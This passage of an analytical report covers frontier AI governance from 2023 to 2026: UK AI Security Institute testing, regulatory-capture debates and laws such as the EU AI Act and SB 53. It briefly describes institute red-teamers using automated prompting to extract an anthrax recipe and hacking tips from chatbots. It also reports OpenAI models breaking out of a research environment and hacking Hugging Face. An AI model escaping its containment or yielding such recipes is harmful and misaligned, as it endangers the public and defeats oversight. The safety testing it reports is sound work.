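| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025 to 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Government adviser and technology founder |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the taskforce, chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Civil servant |

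Leung is the only one of the nine whose published biography includes a post at GovAI. Counting everyone with an Oxford job or degree would make the governance group's share look at least three times as large.

The first advisory board had seven members. Three held senior national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Clifford was vice-chair. The taskforce described none of them as holding a post at GovAI or FHI. But Bengio had recently written "Model evaluation for extreme risks" with several GovAI researchers, so he could bring the group's ideas to the board.

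These counts leave out junior staff. GovAI reports that some of its former fellows joined the institute, and it lent people to the science department before the summit, but it gives neither names nor numbers. GovAI's share of the whole staff could therefore be larger or smaller than its share of the leadership.

By late 2026 most of the institute's leaders had come from government. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August, and de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute in 2023, took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

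### "Emerging Processes" and the July 2023 paper

Five days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which sets out nine "processes" a frontier AI company might use to keep its models safe. Ministers had asked the leading companies to describe their own policies in the same nine areas, and those descriptions came out the same day.

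The document overlaps a good deal with *Frontier AI Regulation*:

| The government's process | Nearest proposal in the July 2023 paper | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling: set risk limits in advance and prepare to pause if safeguards aren't ready | Assess risks, then let the result decide how to release the model | Close, though the government adds limits fixed in advance |
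| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Test for dangerous capabilities and controllability, with outside experts | Very close |
| Reporting and information sharing | Give regulators information about models and training | Close in content, but voluntary |
| Security, including protection of model weights | Protection against theft, possibly as a condition of a development licence | Same aim, with far more detail from the government |
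| A way for outsiders to report flaws | Respond to new information after release | Loose |
| Labels or watermarks for AI-generated material | None among its initial standards | No match |
| Research on AI risks | Public funding for research on safety standards and tests | Partial, since the government asks companies to do it |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Check users, forbid some uses and keep monitoring | Close |
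| Checks on training data | None among its initial standards | No match |

Some of this overlap clearly has another source. The government acknowledged that companies had already promised six of the nine processes in their White House commitments of July 2023. In the table, these are the six from evaluations to research on risks. In September, Anthropic had also published a policy for scaling up its models responsibly, which tied safeguards to levels of danger.

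The details of the testing process are better evidence of a link. *Emerging Processes* divides the main safety tests into dangerous capabilities and controllability, as the July paper had done. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had used a similar division in May but called the second part alignment. *Emerging Processes* also recommends tests before, during and after training, as both papers did. Whoever drafted the government document had probably read the July paper or talked to its authors.

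It is less clear how the ideas reached the document. The government said it had worked with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society throughout. GovAI had staff on loan to the department at the time. Leung arrived in the month of publication, probably too late to shape most of such a long document. The taskforce was also working with ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and could have given much of the same advice.

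In some places the government asked for more than Anderljung and colleagues had. The researchers wanted outside examiners to have enough time and roughly the same version of the model that users would get. *Emerging Processes* also suggests giving examiners versions without safety features and letting them train the model further. This makes for a better test, because someone who steals a model can make the same changes. The government also included tests for bias and discrimination.

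The practices for reporting before training are stricter than they first appear. A company would tell the authorities how much compute it planned to use, where the compute was and who supplied it. It would also describe the training data and planned tests, present evidence from smaller models, and explain why the run was safe enough to go ahead. An application for the development licence discussed in the July paper might have contained similar information, but under the reporting practices officials could not have refused permission.

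The two documents also define frontier AI differently. Anderljung and colleagues defined it by its possible danger to the public, whereas the government meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The government's definition is closer to the novelty-based one that some of the paper's authors preferred, and it has the same drawbacks. Neither definition includes a compute threshold.

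*Emerging Processes* differs most from the paper on enforcement. It covers two of the paper's three building blocks, standards and information for regulators, but only as suggestions, and it omits the third, ways to make companies comply. The government described its list as a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination of policies. It took up much of the paper's advice on what companies should do, but not the argument that self-regulation was likely to be inadequate for frontier models and that somebody would have to make companies comply.

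### Testing without regulatory powers

The AI Security Institute now does much of the outside testing that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. It examines leading models before and after release, publishes testing software that anyone can use, and has more than £15 million for grants to other researchers. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

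The New York Times describes a session in which four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a detailed recipe. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

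These results support what the July paper called the deployment safety problem, that developers can't make a model behave well in every situation. They are weaker evidence that the models were dangerous by the paper's standard, which is whether a model adds to what people could do without it. A recipe from a model could be wrong or available elsewhere.

The institute's tests of hacking ability come closer to measuring danger. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could work through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

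Anthropic, however, decided who could test Mythos and whether to release it. The institute has no regulatory power. It sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The supervisory authority in the July paper could have demanded documents, inspected premises, ordered audits and fined companies, and under a licensing system it could also have blocked a release. The institute's staff told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. A company may also share more with testers who can't punish it, though not if the company has something serious to hide.

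Accounts differ on how much the institute can see. It claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both may be true if companies explain their safety methods but keep their training methods secret. Either way, the institute sees less than a regulator would under the July paper's proposals, and outsiders can't easily check its work because it keeps much of its research private.

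Access can also depend on foreign governments. In 2026 the United States asked companies to withhold new models from the institute before release. It later reversed the request, but the episode showed that Britain could lose early access even if no company wanted to end it. A British law would help only partly, since a developer could keep an unreleased model in the United States.

Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but three years after Bletchley they could still decline outside evaluation. On 30 November 2026, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. The government also promised another £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI. The institute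 was to publish proposed international standards for governments to discuss at the next G20 meeting.

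## The charges of regulatory capture and distraction

In the autumn of 2023, while Britain was hiring researchers to test frontier models, journalists began to investigate the people who had drawn governments' attention to extreme risks. Critics have since often conflated three claims: that people with ties to AI companies set the agenda, that the resulting regulator would serve the leading companies, and that attention to extreme risks distracts from the harms AI already does.

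Any of these can be true without the others. A shareholder in an AI company may propose a rule that costs the company money, and a regulator may end up protecting large companies even if disinterested academics designed it.

### Ties to the AI companies

Politico's October 2023 report was largely about congressional staff. Three senators were leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and each had a fellow from the Horizon Institute working on AI or biosecurity. At least two fellows attended a closed meeting in September between senators and the heads of technology companies. Open Philanthropy had paid for the first group of fellows, and Politico listed its connections to two leading AI companies:

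- Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
- Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

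Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had also just joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on laws their backers might profit from.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated its donors or grantees. The OpenAI grant paid for safety research and bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer removed his personal gain, though the charity still has more to spend if Anthropic prospers.

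Horizon denied choosing fellows for their views on long-term risks or sending them to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon may not have chosen fellows for their views, but the programme was at first advertised to people likely to agree with its funder. RAND said it had reviewed whether Matheny's seat on the trust created a conflict of interest, and that he had no financial interest in the company.

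In June 2023, the month Matheny recommended licensing to Congress, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it. This weakens the charge that the push for licensing was a coordinated effort to enrich Anthropic. Altman's support for licensing fits the accusation better, but he could get a hearing in Washington without Open Philanthropy's help.

Shared beliefs explain many of these ties at least as well as money does. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how people who feared advanced AI helped create the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on extinction risks from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. So the companies took some of their ideas about risk from the same circles that later advised governments. A shared outlook can still distort policy,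 because people who agree may not notice what they have left out.

Senator Ted Cruz argued that the executive order protected established companies. His letter for the Senate Commerce Committee drew on Politico's December 2023 report about RAND and the order. He noted that a RAND researcher had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. But he also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; most of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The order also imposed reporting duties on the companies that Cruz thought it favoured.

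In Britain, the journalistic non-profit The Citizens investigated the government's taskforce for Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* and found several connections on the advisory board. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, had co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First, whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy. His Alignment Research Center was a partner of the taskforce. Politico had already raised concerns in September 2023 about the centre and about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak. Yoshua Bengio directed Mila, a Montreal institute that had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.

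Some of these connections are much more serious than others. Clifford had a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard, because he was helping to run a summit on companies such as DeepMind while DeepMind's chief executive had money in Clifford's business. Google's donations to a large academic institute are much weaker evidence of a conflict for Bengio, who had called for outside checks on companies like Google. The science department did not tell The Citizens how it applied its conflict-of-interest rules to board members. Ian Hogarth, the chair, had to sell his shares in AI developers.

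Politico also reported that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" British work on advanced AI. That overstates their position in the later institute, where most of the known leaders came from the civil service, universities or industry.

The July 2023 paper is a more direct case of industry involvement, since seven of its 24 authors worked for AI developers. Howard pointed out that other authors had connections to organisations funded by investors in OpenAI and Google. People close to the companies clearly helped set the agenda, but whether the companies benefited depends on what the rules would do.

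### Whether licences would protect the leaders

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the existing leaders because only some companies could cope with it. Her argument matches the classic theory of regulatory capture, which dates from the economist George Stigler's work in 1971 and holds that established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out.

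Levine answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs only on companies that already had vast resources, and that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they were building less dangerous systems and could be exempt.

Raji and Levine seem to have different competitors in mind. Suppose that complying with a licence costs $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A company that spends $2 billion a year on its models pays 1 percent extra. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing, so Levine is right about that company. But a challenger that spends $100 million on its first frontier model pays 20 percent extra, and may also wait months for permission. The rule therefore protects the leaders most from the few companies about to catch up with them.

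Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller firms, but these subsidies would reduce the cost, not the delay. Exemptions also wouldn't address Howard's worry that licensed companies would keep the full models to themselves.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, examined how capture might happen in practice. They defined it as a policy that harms the public interest and that results from industry influence. A company that persuades officials to do something useful has not captured them, and neither has one that lobbies for a bad law and fails. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

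| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to people of high status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The high figure for agenda-setting supports the critics. But most of the experts feared that industry would use its influence to get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors. Most also thought American AI policy had not yet been captured. The sample was small, and Wei was a fellow at RAND, one of the organisations under suspicion.

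The lobbying over actual laws mostly fits the experts' view. Companies fought against including general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. According to one interviewee, they tried to widen its exemption for open-source models and raise its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company hoping to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted the opposite. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them.

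Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) also use the term broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They regard the companies' control over both regulation and the public narrative as a threat to the rule of law.

Anthropic is the main exception to this pattern, because it has come to support stricter rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses it of using fear to obtain regulations that only it could easily follow. In August 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company tried to design proposals that slowed down frontier developers and helped smaller competitors. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences and is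 known for long queues.) Levine gave the same reply in 2023, and neither reply covers a challenger just above the exemption.

Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice between regulation and competition. San Francisco regulates restaurants strictly and still has more than 3,000. This shows that regulation needn't create a monopoly, but it is only moderately reassuring about AI, because developing a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant.

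By mid-2026 Anthropic had repeatedly urged governments to create an authority that could block unsafe models. On 12 June, a day after Amodei published an essay on AI policy, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A company that had captured its regulator is unlikely to have been an early target. But the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that the company might still benefit, because the episode made other developers want a predictable system of government approval.

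In May 2026, Sacks himself played a key part, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Wei and colleagues had warned that companies sometimes make accusations of capture out of self-interest.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress focuses on technology only briefly. He argued that if legislators get one chance to pass a law on AI and use it to address hypothetical disasters, they will do nothing about biased or invasive systems already in use. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once, which did not address his concern about legislators.

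Many others shared his concern in 2023 and 2024. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses the editorial critically. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), the House of Lords said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

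One version of the distraction argument, that people who hear about extinction worry less about everyday harms, is easy to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

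They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, a second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

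The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the P-values upwards, because with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
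| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks. The only result that supports the distraction argument came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would have less impact. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

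This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it can't show what years of such coverage would do. It is also weak evidence about Congress, because a person can easily worry about two things at once, while a committee that spends a day on pandemics can't spend that day on hiring software. Staff, hearings and research grants are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, that the experiments don't settle how institutions choose their priorities and whom they fund.

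Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at what politicians had done. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as frontier models. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs were possible. One co-author worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks and once funded GovAI.

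Their examples show that governments can deal with both subjects, but not how much more they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Since no one can observe that directly, the best available check is whether legislators spent their limited time mainly on extreme risks. In Congress, they don't seem to have done so. The Senate subcommittee behind the May 2023 hearing on rules for AI held six hearings in its AI oversight series. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

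Congress also did not use its one chance on licensing. By August 2024 members had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had stalled. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) blamed industry lobbying, which they thought the feud between the two camps had made easier. They suggested policies that both camps could support, including outside audits, public reporting of AI incidents, more expertise in government, and clear liability for developers. Toner belongs to the network under criticism, so she had an interest in ending the feud. But neither camp had got the law it wanted from Congress, which supports her argument.

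Britain is a better example for the critics. In 2023 the government set up a well-funded body to study frontier models, but it left most other harms to existing regulators and passed no new law to help them. The government clearly put frontier models first, though it might not have spent the money on those regulators even without the new body.

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated systems on society, criticises longtermism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, then on this view a 1 percent chance of it counts as 100 billion lives, over ten times the number of people now alive, and outweighs any present injustice. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object that the 1 percent is only somebody's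 opinion, and that human rights can't be traded off in this way. They add that the slow decay of democratic institutions might be just as plausible a route to disaster, but is harder to quantify.

This is a serious objection to the philosophy of some of GovAI's funders, but it is weaker against the July 2023 paper, whose argument doesn't depend on concern for people in the far future. A cyber attack or an engineered pandemic would harm people alive today.

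Loi and colleagues also argue that companies like to talk about extinction because it requires no sacrifice from them in the near term. This argument was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer.

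### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2023 the critics accused Open Philanthropy's network of helping the AI industry. Two years later Sacks, then Trump's adviser, accused it of turning the public against AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors linked to effective altruism.

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She estimated that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on the subject, and that Open Philanthropy had given by far the most. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and also valued the technology's benefits.

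The donors did spend the money, but the poll is poor evidence that their spending made Americans distrust AI. China and the United States differ in many other ways that could affect opinions of AI. If the donors had created the distrust, Americans would probably worry mainly about the dangers the donors talk about, but Hoes and Gilardi found that they worry more about immediate harms.

Some campaigners have reached the same conclusion about their own messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in AI policy, found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage of AI in 27 countries and found that existential risk made up only a small part of it.

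## What governments adopted, 2023 to 2026

Governments adopted much of the 2023 agenda while critics and defenders were still debating it. By December 2026 the EU, California and New York had passed laws that singled out the most capable models, and two American presidents had signed orders about them. None of these measures required developers to get permission before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to take two models off the market.

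The table compares each measure with the six proposals. "Voluntary" means that a company can refuse without breaking a law.

| Measure | Separate class | Compute threshold | Reports to government | Testing before release | State testing body | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Yes | 10^26 | Compulsory | Developers report any results | Partly | No |
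| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | 10^25 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Yes | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Yes | 10^26 | Compulsory | Compulsory | No | No |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | 10^26 | Compulsory | Developers disclose what they do | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Yes | 10^26 | Compulsory | Developers disclose what they do | No | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Yes | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yes | Ruled out |
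| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Two named models | No | No | No | No | For exports |
| Joint commitment, September 2026 | Yes | No | No | Voluntary | No | No |
| Britain, end of 2026 | In policy, not in law | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yes | No |

### From promises to compulsory reports

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have new models red-teamed by people inside and outside the company, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect unreleased weights from theft. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The companies had therefore accepted a separate class for frontier models, but nobody had set a numerical threshold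 for it. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some of this compulsory. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the weights, and how their models had done in red-team tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in under 12 days, had to report those too.

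The order did not require anyone to run or pass the tests, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. Anyone who wilfully withholds it risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress's approval, so America's first compulsory reporting scheme lasted less than 15 months.

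### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU went further. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had sorted applications by risk, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show that it doesn't. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as how many businesses use it. This partly answers Hooker's complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models below it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make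 it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Act gave companies time to adjust by delaying the Commission's power to fine them until August 2026.

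Because these duties are broad, independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, brings in outside evaluators in most cases, and sends the AI Office a report on each new model by its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act.

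The result resembles the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues described as a step between self-regulation and licensing. A developer can release a model without waiting for the regulator's response, but the regulator can intervene afterwards. Intervening after release works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

### California and New York

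SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, came closest of the American bills to keeping dangerous models off the market. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered modified versions of these models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This provision narrowed a loophole that Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out.

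Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and assess whether the model could help cause "critical harm". Critical harm meant disasters such as mass casualties or a cyber attack that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year.

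Under California's SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk themselves instead of needing a licence, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which regulates the same models mainly by requiring their developers to disclose information. The strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report with each new model and a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law also requires them to follow the framework they publish.

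SB 53 covers some risks that arise before release. Every three months, these companies must send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anderljung and colleagues had hoped that a development licence would give regulators similar early warning.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. In June 2025 the legislature passed a bill that forbade the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

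| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute; 30 percent for later violations |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
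| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

These fines differ widely for a large company. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with $500 million worth of compute and then breaks one rule. The EU could fine it $600 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a $50 million fine if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, and SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million. A $1 million fine would barely affect a company of that size, so SB 53 depends on companies caring about their reputations or about how a court might treat a broken promise.

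### Why reporting passed and licensing did not

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and that could change as it did. But he agreed that the state needed safety rules and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe.

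Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models can't have been decisive, since SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also takes no more account of how people use a model, which was another of his objections. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have banned some releases and required yearly audits, while SB 53 does neither. New York's RAISE Act also lost its ban on some releases but kept its disclosure rules.

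To enforce a ban or grant a licence, somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Nobody had reliable tests for that in 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues admitted. A reporting rule lets a government put off the decision and learn something in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, makes this the main case for the law. If lawmakers act too early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws. Illinois has followed SB 53's approach.

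Reporting was also easier for companies to accept. The leading developers were already publishing safety policies, so SB 53 mostly required them to keep doing so and to be truthful about it. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Biden could demand reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but no existing law clearly let a president license AI models, and Congress never passed one that did. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued in 2026 that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing without such a law. If courts also decided that a model's output was protected speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to judicial review.

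### The order and the letter of June 2026

The Trump administration had promised to remove burdens on AI companies, but it became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed officials to develop a secret set of tests for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

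The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and help choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing or approval before release.

A test of hacking ability measures danger more directly than a compute threshold, but it covers only one of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. A model could be very good at designing viruses and stay outside the class. Developers also can't check a classified threshold themselves before training. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* treats both compute thresholds and classified tests as first filters, which officials should combine with evaluations, incident reports and checks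 on changes made after training.

The order also assigned much of the work to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the lead role in evaluation should go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which already had experience testing models.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, to everyone. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend against cyber attacks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide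 within hours.

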